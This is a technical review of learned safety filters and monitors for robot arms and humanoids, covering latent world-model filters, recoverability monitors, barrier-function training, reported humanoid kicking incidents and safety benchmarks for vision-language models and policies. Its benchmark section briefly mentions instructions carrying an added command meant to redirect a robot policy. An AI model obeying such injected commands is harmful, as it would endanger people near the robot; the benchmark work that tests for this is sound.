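Switching replaced every spill with a stalled task, while LatentCBF replaced most of them with successful lifts. There were no spills in 60 trials, but by the rule of three the true rate could still be as high as 5 per cent, and the trials covered only three starting positions. From one of these positions, LatentCBF failed to lift the bag in 60 per cent of trials, partly because its corrections led to situations the task policy had not learned to handle.

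### A constraint given as an image

Latent Safety Filters need retraining for every new constraint. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the user show the robot an image of what it must avoid, such as chocolates in a particular part of the table. The margin measures how much the current latent state differs from that image. The value network receives the image's latent state as an extra input, and training uses random images from the recordings as constraints.

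The raw latent states of a world model gave a poor measure of similarity, so Agrawal and colleagues trained a small projector network to make similarity follow the real distance between objects. They then used conformal prediction to choose how similar a state must be to count as a failure.

In tests on the simulated car with 50 different constraint images, AnySafe accepted 8.2 per cent of unsafe states, compared with 4.1 per cent for a filter trained on one fixed obstacle. A third filter, which had a fixed obstacle but used the similarity measure, accepted 8.0 per cent. Most of the increase therefore seems to come from the similarity measure rather than the ability to change constraints. Without the projector, AnySafe accepted 48 per cent of unsafe states.

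The conformal step had a target of recognising 99.5 per cent of failures, but this covers only failures already present. Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value and assume that the value's errors are small, but the 8.2 per cent suggests that they were not.

On a real Franka arm, the researchers replayed 30 sweeping movements that pushed objects towards a forbidden region. AnySafe succeeded more often than a set of three filters trained on fixed regions. It also detected a forbidden region between two of the trained ones, which all three filters missed. The constraint image must resemble one from the world model's training data, and the projector needs labels for the objects' positions. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extends the idea to constraints given in words.

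### Hazards the camera cannot see

An image-based filter cannot respond to a hazard if the images contain no evidence of it. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* describes two Franka arm experiments on this problem.

In the first experiment, the arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72 degrees Celsius. With colour and infrared cameras, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With the colour camera alone, it left the pan on the hotplate in 85 per cent of trials. A simple classifier on the colour images was 87 per cent accurate, but only 63 per cent accurate when safe and unsafe images counted equally.

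The researchers then trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour images, so that the robot needed only the colour camera during operation. The filter now lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures. It had learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but it still could not observe the wax's temperature.

In the second experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The camera images could show a spill but not whether one was about to happen. This test used predicted rollouts and a prepared fallback instead of a learned safety value. With the camera alone, the model assigned a failure probability below 0.2 to more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor added, it made this mistake once in 50 trials.

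Conformal prediction can compensate by lowering the failure probability at which the robot stops. For a target of 12 per cent false acceptances, it set the threshold at 0.02 with the camera alone and 0.24 with the touch sensor. Both versions then poured from a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials. With an empty bottle, the camera-only version intervened needlessly in 82 per cent of trials and the version with touch in 40 per cent.

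*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes a way to estimate from recorded data what share of safe actions a filter must reject. The method groups similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains both safe and unsafe examples, a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject the safe ones to avoid accepting the unsafe ones. The overlap is the share of all safe examples that fall in these mixed cells. If 200 of 1,000 safe examples share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 20 per cent, and such a filter must reject at least those 200 to avoid accepting any recorded unsafe example.

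Sometimes the image does show the hazard, but the world model's encoder discards that information. In a simulated navigation task, Mootz and colleagues compared three ways of adding safety labels. A separate encoder trained only on those labels had the lowest overlap, and its filter rejected the fewest safe actions. Such an encoder can recover details that the world model dropped, but it can't recover information missing from the image, such as the temperature of wax that looks the same hot or cold.

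### Correcting a value that is too high

The learned value may overestimate the margin that the learned safety policy can achieve. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, measure this error by running the safety policy from recorded states and comparing the outcome with the prediction. If the predicted margin is 4 and the run achieves 3, the overestimate is 1. They use conformal prediction to compute a correction from these overestimates, and the filter switches to the safety policy when the value minus the correction is zero or less.

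They tested the method in a simulated overtaking task with three vehicles, using exact positions instead of camera images. They trained five value functions that differed only in their random starting weights and calibrated each on 10,000 states. The task policy alone collided or left the road in 46 per cent of 50 runs. With the corrected filters, the rate ranged from 2 to 22 per cent.

The filter with the largest correction performed worst. It handed control to the safety policy so early that the policy had to act in situations unlike those it was trained on. A larger margin can therefore make a learned filter less safe. A combined filter, which used the highest of the five corrected values at each step, failed in 4 per cent of runs.

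Changing when the handover happens can also break exchangeability, so Tabbara and colleagues add a test of complete runs with the final filter. With two failures in 50 such runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 12 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

Newer methods adjust the correction during operation. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares predicted latent states with those inferred from later images. When the differences grow, the filter uses the lowest safety value across a wider range of possible latent states. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) calibrates the world model's prediction error on held-out data and plans movements that allow for it. Both can allow for a model's inaccuracy, but neither can restore information missing from the images.

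### From objects to people

In the camera-based hardware tests, the hazards were sweets, chocolates, wax and rice, and no person was at risk from the arm. Sweets move mainly because the robot moves the bag, so the robot's action helps to predict their motion. A person also moves independently of the robot, and the world model would have to predict those movements too.

The value calculation would also need to change. When a world model predicts several possible next states, Latent Safety Filters average their values. Suppose a hand could move in ten equally likely ways, nine of which lead to a margin of 10 centimetres and one to a margin of −5. The average is 8.5 centimetres, so the filter accepts an action that has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the limit. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled predictions instead, which resembles Kiemel's suggestion of running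 many simulations. This helps only if the world model has learned that people sometimes make the dangerous movement.

Training the model would require recordings of many people near a moving robot. Researchers could avoid staging collisions by defining failure as the robot and a person coming too close, which is harmless at low speed, and could use a shield such as SARA shield to prevent dangerous contact during recording. The recordings would still contain few of the fast, startled movements that matter most.

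Contact force is hard to judge from camera images. A hand resting against a gripper can look the same as one that the gripper is pressing hard against the table, so the robot would probably need force or touch sensors. Speed is also a problem, because a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels about 11 centimetres between decisions if the robot makes 15 decisions a second. A filter that waits until the last safe moment to intervene leaves little margin for that movement.

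The M&Ms result suggests testing on people whose movements differ from those in the training data, such as children if all the recordings show adults. Independent motion tracking could measure the actual distance between the person and the robot and show how often the filter accepted an action that broke the clearance limit. Testing the safety policy would need volunteers who can react to its evasive movements. The arm would need to be slow or padded, with a separate, proven system ready to stop it.

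## Humanoid robots, for which stopping may be unsafe

An arm bolted to a table can brake and stay still, and SARA shield relies on this as its fallback. A walking humanoid has to keep moving its feet and shifting its weight to stay upright. If a shield locks its joints in mid-stride, the robot tips over like a pole. The top of a falling uniform pole 1.3 metres tall hits the floor at about 6 metres per second, nearly 25 times the reduced speed of 0.25 metres per second for industrial robots.

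A simple model of balance, the linear inverted pendulum, shows what a walking robot needs in order to stop. It treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height z. To bring that mass to rest, the robot has to press on the ground at a distance

d = v · √(z / g)

ahead of it, where v is the walking speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a mass 0.7 metres above the ground, d is 13 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second and 27 centimetres at 1 metre per second. If the robot's toes reach only 12 centimetres ahead, it must take another step in both cases.

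Suppose a person's foot is where that step has to land. An evaluator that scores contact would reject the step, while one that scores recoverability, the robot's ability to regain its balance, would reject standing still. The robot may be able to step to one side instead, but after a hard push it may have no harmless option.

### Learning from which states a humanoid can recover

In *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that hands control to a balancing policy before a fall becomes unavoidable. They used Unitree's G1, a humanoid with 29 joints.

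The monitor scores the robot's current state by estimating what would happen if the balancing policy took over. A function g measures how far the robot is from standing upright and still, and it is zero or negative once the robot gets there. The score is

V(x) = average of the smallest g reached within 3 seconds

so a low value is good. The average covers random differences in friction, body mass, motor response and sensor noise. Unlike the safety value in the previous section, V depends on one particular fallback.

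As with Latent Safety Filters, averaging can hide a bad outcome. Suppose the balancing policy starts four times from the same state. In three runs g drops to −0.4, and in the fourth the robot falls and g never gets below 0.8. The average is −0.1, so the state looks recoverable even though the robot fell in one of the four runs. In operation, the monitor uses a stricter threshold and intervenes when V is above −0.2.

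Collecting the training data was the hard part. Researchers cannot place a simulated humanoid in random postures, because its limbs may overlap with each other or the floor, and the simulator then produces meaningless results. Simulations that start only from normal walking miss most of the states near a fall. Feng and colleagues therefore trained a second policy, the explorer, to find these states. It offsets the hip joints and pushes the torso with up to 50 newtons, and it is rewarded for reaching states where the monitor's predictions are uncertain, unless recovery is clearly impossible. The balancing policy then runs from those states, and the results become new training data. After 30 rounds, which took about six hours, the monitor treats any state that is still unfamiliar as unrecoverable.

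To test the monitor on unfamiliar states, the researchers pushed the simulated robot with 100 newtons for a second and ran the balancing policy 100 times from each resulting state. The monitor correctly classified 89 per cent of the recoverable states, up from 67 per cent before exploration. Of the states it classified as recoverable, 5.6 per cent were not.

They then pushed the robot's pelvis, torso or foot as it walked, running 4,096 trials per setting. The degraded policy in the table had severe sensor noise and blackouts.

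| Walking policy and longest push | Falls without monitor (%) | Falls with monitor (%) | Trials in which the monitor intervened (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no push | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy, 0.1 s | 0.63 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| Healthy, 0.3 s | 12.2 | 8.9 | 20.2 |
| Degraded, no push | 35.0 | 10.6 | 93.3 |
| Degraded, 0.3 s | 47.8 | 20.8 | 94.8 |

With the healthy policy, the monitor predicted every fall, but the balancing policy prevented only about a quarter of the falls under the longest pushes. The monitor intervened in 20.2 per cent of these trials, although only 12.2 per cent ended in a fall without the monitor, so roughly 40 per cent of the interventions seem to have been unnecessary.

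Under the longest pushes, the robot's torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall. The robot could use that time to choose a less harmful way of falling, but a person nearby would have little time to step away.

The trial on a real G1 was only a demonstration, without failure rates. Feng and colleagues also note that the scores are uncalibrated and that the explorer can find only states its own actions can reach. The monitor has no information about people, so a recovery step by its balancing policy onto someone's foot could count as a success. Feng and colleagues suggest extending the method to forbid collisions during recovery, but did not test this on the humanoid.

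### Choosing an action when none is safe

Projection works only if at least one available action is safe. Otherwise, the filter needs another rule. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that handles both cases with one formula, without separately checking whether a safe correction exists.

The method measures harm as the depth to which any part of the robot enters a protected region, such as the space around a person. A safety critic, trained with a form of the reachability recursion, estimates Q(s, a), the deepest entry from now on if the robot does its best after action a. Zero or less means that the robot stays out. The filter is a second network, trained to turn the proposed action a into an executed action â that minimises

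‖â − a‖² + λ · max(0, Q(s, â) + δ)

where δ is a small margin and λ sets the weight of safety. If some actions are safe, the second term is zero for them, and the filter should pick the one closest to the proposal. If none is safe, a large λ makes the filter favour the action with the least predicted harm.

Suppose a push has left the robot with two options, and δ is zero. A small correction changes the action by 0.1 and leads to an entry of 20 centimetres, while a large one changes it by 1.0 and leads to an entry of 5 centimetres. With λ at 1 per metre, the total penalty is 0.21 for the small correction and 1.05 for the large one, so the filter chooses the small one. With λ at 10, the penalties are 2.01 and 1.5, so it chooses the large one. In a simple test with a mass moving along a line, cutting λ to a quarter of its normal maximum reduced the share of safe runs from 100 per cent to almost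 none.

Zhang and colleagues tested FAITH on a simulated G1 over 4,096 runs per task. They compared it with a barrier filter that treats the robot as a moving disc and corrects only its walking velocity. When the robot only had to walk near protected regions, it stayed out of them in 99.95 per cent of runs with FAITH and in 80.4 per cent without a filter. FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered policy's reward. The strictest barrier filter was equally safe but kept only 86 per cent.

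In a harder task, the robot received a push at the start of each run:

| Method | Runs outside the region (%) | Task reward | Average deepest entry where every method failed (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 21.5 | 123 | 25 |
| Barrier filter, loosest setting | 60.1 | 116 | 17 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 84.5 | 116 | 17 |
| FAITH | 85.5 | 80 | 15 |

FAITH's lead of one percentage point over the strictest barrier filter could be due to chance. Its reward is lower because it avoids contact differently. After a strong push, the robot stops trying to balance and falls away from the region, landing on its legs and torso. No one programmed this behavior. The researchers did not count falling as unsafe, and they used a separate penalty to train the robot to protect its head and hands.

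A fall would therefore count as a failure under the recoverability monitor but as a success under FAITH if the robot lands clear of the protected region. FAITH's priority makes more sense beside a person, provided the region covers everyone nearby. A robot that falls away from one person could land on another whom its sensors have missed.

Even with FAITH, the robot entered the region in about 600 of the 4,096 pushed runs. Depth of entry does not measure how severe the contact would be. Tests on the real G1 used boxes in place of a person, and Zhang and colleagues report no success rates for them. The robot's laser scanner updated ten times a second, so a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second would travel 16 centimetres between scans.

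### Training with a filter and running without one

Other researchers use the safety condition to train the policy and then remove the filter. In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues filter the policy's proposed velocities with a control barrier function during simulated training. The policy also loses reward when it breaks the barrier condition, and it loses more when the filter makes larger corrections.

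They measured the effect of removing the filter in a two-dimensional navigation task with a simulated point robot, using 1,000 random layouts:

| Training method | Success with filter while running (%) | Success without it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and safety reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Safety reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4 |

A policy trained with the filter alone came to depend on it. The safety reward accounts for most of the success without a filter, and training with both the reward and the filter led to success on only eight more layouts in 1,000 than training with the reward alone. The gap was wider when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, with success rates of 91.7 per cent for both and 87.6 per cent for the reward alone.

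Yang and colleagues then trained a G1 to avoid obstacles and climb stairs. The real robot steered around obstacles even when its velocity command pointed at them, and it climbed stairs with steps 30 centimetres high. Yang and colleagues do not say how many trials they ran, and the obstacles did not move.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DODGER*, extend the idea to moving people but object to how CBF-RL filters actions during training. If a filter corrects every bad action, the policy never encounters the situations its own actions would lead to, and may handle them badly once the filter is gone. DODGER therefore carries out the policy's own action in simulation, where a collision hurts nobody. It computes the filtered action only for comparison, and lowers the reward according to how much the two actions differ and how large any violation is.

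Its barrier function depends on relative motion as well as distance:

h = v_apart + λ · v_side² + μ

Here v_apart is the speed at which the robot and the person move apart, which is negative when they approach, and v_side is their relative sideways speed. The values of λ and μ change with distance and relative speed. Suppose the two approach head-on at a relative speed of 1 metre per second, λ is 1 and μ is 0.8. Then h is −0.2, which is unsafe. If they also move sideways relative to each other at 0.6 metres per second, with λ and μ unchanged, h rises to 0.16, which is safe.

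In a simulation with 20 obstacles moving at up to 0.6 metres per second, DODGER reached a 95 per cent success rate after 114 million training steps. Park and colleagues' own adaptation of CBF-RL was still at 72 per cent after 600 million steps, although a variant that penalised only the most critical obstacle reached 95 per cent after 277 million. On a simple car problem with a known solution, DODGER's critic identified 95 per cent of the unsafe states, compared with 71 per cent for CBF-RL.

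Park and colleagues also describe a run in which a real G1 walked among five pedestrians and reached its goal without a collision. The barrier value fell below zero on three occasions. On two of them, the software misjudged the speed of a nearly stationary pedestrian because it had merged two people into one obstacle or had only just separated them. On the third, a pedestrian moved at an estimated 0.9 metres per second, which is faster than any obstacle in training but still well below the standard design value of 1.6 metres per second. A single run is also very weak evidence of the collision rate.

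### What is lost with the runtime filter

The best argument for removing the filter is that its model of the robot is too simple. A barrier filter for a humanoid usually treats it as a disc that can change velocity as commanded, but the real robot has to change velocity by stepping. A sudden correction could require a movement that upsets its balance. A policy trained to use the whole body for avoidance can slow down before the danger is acute. Yang and colleagues add that noisy estimates of the robot's state make an explicit filter hard to use on hardware.

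Saving computing time is a weaker reason, because the correction in CBF-RL is a single formula when there is one obstacle, and FAITH's trained filter was 18 times as fast as a search through sampled actions.

Without a filter, however, nothing checks the policy's output before it reaches the motors, so the robot carries out any mistake the policy makes in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers have to retest the robot's safety after every change to the policy, whereas they could test a separate filter once and keep it through retraining. They also lose the record of the filter's interventions, which could warn them that the policy is getting worse.

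CBF-RL's own results support keeping the filter. In the navigation task, removing it from the policy trained with both methods raised failures from 10 to 73 in 1,000. The filter used an accurate model of that simple robot, so it would probably help a humanoid less. Neither study compares the same humanoid policy with and without a runtime filter.

A filter is also not fully independent of the system it checks if the two share sensors. In the pedestrian run, a filter using DODGER's barrier would have received the same false speeds and might have intervened needlessly at least twice. A filter with its own sensors would protect against more faults, but it would still need a fallback that keeps the robot from falling on someone.

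### Public incidents in 2026

In June, a video spread of a G1 in a clown wig kicking a boy in the stomach. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*, quoting the newspaper Shanghai Daily, places the incident at a tourist attraction in Xinjiang. The boy was not seriously hurt, and his mother said staff were slow to react. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports that the parents said staff were controlling the robot and that it was not autonomous. This is the parents' claim, not the finding of an investigation.

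If they are right, a person chose the kick and the robot's controller carried it out. A recoverability score would probably have allowed it, because a robot can kick a child without losing its balance. A contact score could have blocked it by comparing the space the leg would sweep through with the boy's position. To do this, the evaluator would have to check remote commands as well as the policy's own actions, and the robot would have to detect the boy. DODGER's barrier would not be enough, because it represents the robot as a circle on the floor and does not model a swinging leg.

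The September incident took place in Shaoxing on the 7th. According to adn Noticias' *¿Ataque de robot humanoide?* (2026), an engineer started the robot's program, and seconds later the robot kicked the remote control out of his hand. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme*, which credits Reuters, reports that he avoided a second kick and was not injured. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* says that the developers had not announced a cause, but RT en Español's *Un robot fuera de control protagoniza un momento insólito durante una prueba* (2026) says that they blamed faulty control feedback or a miscalibrated motion sensor.

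The robot ended with a martial-arts bow, so the kick may have been part of a stored routine performed too close to the engineer. In that case, the engineer chose the routine and its program determined the kick. A fault could also have changed the movement. A contact score might have blocked the kick either way, unless it was computed from the wrong leg position because it relied on the same miscalibrated sensor. The kick also left the engineer without his remote control just when he needed it, which is a reason to put the evaluator and its fallback on the robot.

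An earlier case shows the conflict between regaining balance and avoiding contact more directly. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Ρομπότ χτύπησε παιδί κατά τη διάρκεια επίδειξης* (2026) reports that a G1 lost its balance in front of an audience and struck a man in the face, causing bleeding. A social-media post reproduced in the article claims that the robot was trying to stand up with a policy trained to do so by any means. If this unconfirmed account is correct, a score that measured only recovery would have favoured the movement that injured him.

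### Kneeling and safety standards

Agility Robotics has its humanoid robot, Digit, kneel when a person approaches. Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass and can give it a stable posture in which to wait. That posture could therefore serve as the safe final state that SARA shield's proof requires and a standing humanoid lacks.

Kneeling takes time, so the robot has to begin while the person is still far away. If kneeling took 2 seconds, a person approaching at 1.6 metres per second would cover 3.2 metres before the robot finished, several times the distance in the earlier example of a braking arm. Starting that early may be practical in a warehouse aisle, but not for a robot that hands things to people. Kneeling also cannot help a robot that someone has already pushed off balance.

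Industrial safety rules rely heavily on the protective stop, but stopping does not by itself make a balancing robot safe. ISO has a separate project, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright. Like ISO 10218, it is for industrial use, whereas the incidents in Xinjiang happened at public shows with children nearby.

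## Benchmarks for vision-language monitors and policies

An evaluator would have needed to detect that someone was within reach of the robot's leg before it could block the kicks in Xinjiang and Shaoxing. A vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text, can often recognise a person in an unfamiliar scene without a map of the room or separate training for each hazard. It could therefore serve as a monitor that receives camera images and answers questions such as whether the robot is about to touch anyone. Many new policies are also built on vision-language models. Researchers have begun to test how reliable these monitors are and how safely these policies behave.

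### TouchSafeBench

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) present TouchSafeBench in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. Given short clips of a robot near a person, a model must identify whether the robot is currently moving safely, touching its surroundings or touching the person, and predict whether the robot is about to touch either of them.

Human annotators cannot always label such clips correctly, because a light touch may leave no visible trace. The researchers therefore used Habitat 3.0, a simulator that computes every object's position and records at each step whether the robot's body is touching anything. The label is the same whichever camera recorded the event. They generated 2,940 episodes in which a robot either follows a walking person through a home or moves objects in the same room as the person.

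Each clip consists of three still frames. Each question has 450 clips, divided equally among safe movement, contact with the surroundings and contact with the person. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without touching anything. These clips lower the score of a model that raises an alarm whenever someone is close.

The main score is Macro-F1. For each class, the F1 score combines precision and recall:

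F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of clips that the model correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it, and FN the number of clips from that class that it misses. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the classes. In this invented example, a model labels ten clips of each kind:

| True state (invented example) | Labelled safe | Labelled surroundings | Labelled person | F1 |
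|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Touching surroundings | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Touching person | 2 | 0 | 8 | 0.70 |

The model labels 19 of 30 clips correctly, an accuracy of 63 per cent, but its Macro-F1 is only 58 per cent because it misses most contacts with the surroundings. Macro-F1 does not account for how dangerous a mistake is. It penalises mistaking contact with a person for safe movement no more than mistaking it for contact with a table, although only the first mistake would let the robot carry on.

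### What the models got wrong

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a Google model trained for spatial reasoning in robotics. They compared nine visual representations: colour images, four kinds of depth image, and colour combined with each kind of depth. They also varied the viewpoint, using cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head, those cameras plus two outside ones, or only an overhead map of the movements. One human expert labelled the same clips from both camera arrangements.

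These are the results with colour images:

| | Current state, arm and head cameras (Macro-F1, %) | Current state, all cameras (%) | Warning, arm and head cameras (%) | Warning, all cameras (%) | False alarms on near misses, all cameras (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.9 | 56.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.8 | 51.2 | 48.0 | 48.9 | 70.0 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 49.6 | 46.3 | 42.3 | 40.8 | 34.0 |
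| Human expert | 58.3 | 74.1 | 59.9 | 75.3 | 22.2 |

The best model score on either question was 56.2 per cent. The expert scored only about 58 to 60 per cent with the arm and head cameras, so the limited views from those cameras account for much of the difficulty. With all four cameras, the expert improved far more than the models did. Part of the expert's gain may come from practice, because the expert worked through the two camera arrangements in a fixed order.

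On questions about the current state, the models recognised an average of 39 per cent of contacts with a person and 21 per cent of contacts with the surroundings. In some clips, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model inferred that the robot's body was farther back and therefore clear of the wall. In others, it reported a contact only if damage or overlap was visible.

When asked for a warning, the models erred in the other direction and raised an alarm in more than half of the harmless clips. If a robot passed close to people 20 times an hour, GPT-5.5's false-alarm rate on near misses would cause about 15 needless interventions. The models also missed real danger, correctly identifying 57 per cent of imminent contacts with a person and 34 per cent of those with the surroundings. In about half of their errors on contacts with the surroundings, they named the person instead, perhaps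 because a person stands out more than a doorframe.

With depth images alone, GPT-5.5's score for the current state fell from 50.9 to 38.3 per cent. A depth image gives distances from the camera, so the model must still infer where the rest of the robot's body is. The overhead map cut GPT-5.5's false alarms on near misses to 34 per cent, but it also lowered the current-state score to 37.3 per cent, since a map of movements seldom shows whether two bodies are touching.

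The wording of the question does not seem to explain the low scores. In a check on 120 clips per question, GPT-5.5 gained at most 3.3 percentage points from three alternative prompts.

Even a correct warning could come too late. The frames for imminent contact with a person show the scene 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before the touch. The arm in the earlier separation example needed 0.4 seconds to react and stop, so it would not stop in time even if a warning based on the last frame arrived instantly.

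### A check on real recordings

To rule out the simulated images as the cause, Wang and colleagues repeated the test on recordings of people walking around a real wheeled robot. The recordings contain no collisions, so GPT-5.5 had to judge whether the robot was, or would soon be, within a metre of the person wearing the camera. Motion tracking supplied the true distances.

The model judged the current state correctly in 52 per cent of 50 clips, no better than guessing, and raised an alarm on 10 of 12 near misses. It answered the warning question correctly 66 per cent of the time. Its answers almost always followed from its own estimates of distance or movement, but those estimates were poor. In 6 of the 20 frames where the robot was more than two metres away, the model estimated the distance at less than one. Warnings were probably easier because the frames for that question were half a second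 apart, long enough to show the robot approaching.

TouchSafeBench has not tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, which all came out in September 2026. Its scores are for three models from earlier that year, and newer ones may do better.

### Policies beside a simulated person

A vision-language-action model is a policy, built on a vision-language model, that turns images and an instruction into robot motion. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests eight such policies on simulated tasks with a robot arm. In one suite, the arm works with a simulated person, and in another, it reaches around a hand holding an object.

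The benchmark monitors the arm throughout each task. Depending on the task, it counts a violation if the robot touches a protected object or if the gripper presses on something delicate, such as a hand, with more than a set force. A violation ends the episode as a failure, so the reported success rate includes only episodes in which the robot completed the task without breaking a safety limit.

All eight policies learned by imitation. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned them on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, which a motion planner generated from a few key positions that a person chose. The demonstrations covered the two easier levels of each suite but not the third.

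| Policy | Working with a person, standard (safe success, %) | Person and objects shifted (%) | Instructions reworded (%) | Avoiding a hand with an unfamiliar pose and object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 4.0 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68.0 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 42.7 |
| π0 | 26.0 | 30.0 | 20.7 | 0.7 |
| π0.5 | 84.7 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 51.3 |
| UniVLA | 46.7 | 44.0 | 22.0 | 19.3 |
| VLA-JEPA | 81.3 | 83.3 | 59.3 | 46.7 |
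| GR00T N1.5 | 69.3 | 80.7 | 68.0 | 49.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 74.7 | 85.3 | 73.3 | 50.0 |

The difficulty levels of the human-interaction suite are a poor measure of how well a policy copes with unusual human behaviour. Seven of the eight policies did better when the person and objects had moved than in the supposedly easier standard setting, and the hardest level changes the wording of the instruction but not how the person moves. The last column is more informative about physical safety, because it shows results for hands the policies had not trained on, and no policy succeeded much more than half the time.

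A policy can have a low safe success rate without being dangerous. In the trials behind the last column, π0.5 collided in 10.0 per cent of episodes. In about another 39 per cent, it failed to finish the task but hit nothing. Cui and colleagues found that policies often hesitated, got the arm stuck or reached for the wrong object. A motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87.0 per cent of trials and never collided, so most of these tasks were physically possible.

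The avoidance demonstrations made a large difference. Without any fine-tuning, π0.5 collided in 75.7 per cent of episodes. Fine-tuning on demonstrations with no obstacles raised its success rate from 0.7 to 18.7 per cent, but it still collided in 60.3 per cent of episodes, so learning the task was not enough to make it avoid obstacles. Using ten times as many avoidance demonstrations per task cut the collision rate around unfamiliar hands only slightly, from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent.

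Cui and colleagues also tried a safety filter. Vision-language-action models usually output several actions at once, and correcting each separately can make the arm jerk. Their filter applies a control barrier condition to the whole sequence and penalises abrupt changes between actions. In a demonstration on a real arm, π0 knocked over a bottle on the way to a plate without the filter and went around the bottle with it. The filter may violate the condition, with a penalty, when it finds no better solution, so it does not strictly guarantee that the condition holds. No person took part in the demonstration, and the people in the simulation do not behave spontaneously.

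### Four outcomes instead of one

LIBERO-Safety cannot show how often a policy completes its task unsafely, because it ends each episode at the first violation. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lets the task continue and records both whether the robot completed it and whether the robot broke a hard safety limit, which gives four possible outcomes. For example, placing a pot correctly after brushing a hot surface is an unsafe success, while stopping short of the surface and never placing the pot is a safe failure.

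The benchmark covers 13 hazard categories in three groups:

- Physical hazards are excessive force, heat or electrical energy, too little clearance, two robot arms too close together, and steps in the wrong order.
- Language hazards are instructions that are unsafe, contradictory or ambiguous, or that contain an added command meant to redirect the robot.
- Visual hazards are changes in lighting or materials, shifted viewpoints, blocked views, and patterns designed to mislead the policy.

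Only the physical hazards define the 66 basic scenarios. The other categories vary the instruction or the image in those scenarios. Lyu and colleagues call one category "collaborative", but it concerns the distance between the robot's own arms. They leave tests with people to future work.

They report full results for four policies, all of which learn from demonstrations:

| Policy | Task success (%) | Safe success (%) | Unsafe success (%) | Safe failure (%) | Unsafe failure (%) |
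|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 48 | 42 | 6 | 37 | 15 |
| RDT | 40 | 30 | 10 | 34 | 26 |
| Diffusion Policy | 34 | 24 | 10 | 34 | 32 |
| ACT | 32 | 20 | 12 | 31 | 37 |

Task success exceeds safe success by 6 percentage points for OpenVLA-OFT and 12 for ACT. One in eight of OpenVLA-OFT's successes was unsafe, as were three in eight of ACT's. The policies broke a hard limit in 21 to 49 per cent of all episodes, including failed ones.

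Lyu and colleagues conclude that safety depends on how well a policy perceives and controls its movements, and that adding a filter afterwards is not enough. In the table, the policy with the highest task success also had the fewest violations, which supports the first claim. No policy ran with a filter, so the second claim is untested. Comparing four policies also cannot show that further gains in task success would bring the violation rate close to zero.

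The benchmark also measures risk before a limit is broken. Each hazard has a margin, which is positive while the robot is within the limit. The smallest positive margins form a warning zone. If the minimum clearance is 5 centimetres and the warning zone extends another 2 centimetres, an arm 6 centimetres from an obstacle is within the limit but adds to a cumulative cost, and it adds more as the margin shrinks. A separate measure, risk exposure time, counts the steps spent in the warning zone or beyond the limit.

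In one successful attempt to lift a pot, the robot spent 62 per cent of the episode in the warning zone or beyond a limit for at least one hazard. It never crossed the heat limit, but it spent about 40 per cent of the time in the heat warning zone. A count of violations would have missed this exposure, which matters near people because a small unexpected movement could use up the remaining margin.

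Heat was the hardest physical hazard for both the best and the worst policy, with safe success rates of 35 and 12 per cent respectively. On ten selected scenarios, changes to the layout and images reduced safety much more than ordinary rewording did. The reworded level of LIBERO-Safety's human-interaction suite may therefore test one of the less dangerous variations, although ambiguous and malicious instructions did cause sharp drops.

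### How the definition of a collision changes the result

*Successful but Unsafe* presents a benchmark called VLN-SAFE, which runs six published navigation policies through simulated buildings. When a robot drives into a wall, a simulator can either let it glide along the wall (sliding, the usual setting) or keep it where it is (blocking).

The choice between sliding and blocking alone changed success rates by 12 to 36 percentage points on the main set of 1,839 routes. OmniNav, the most successful policy with sliding, fell from 67.5 to 31.4 per cent with blocking. Only three of the papers the researchers surveyed report which setting they used.

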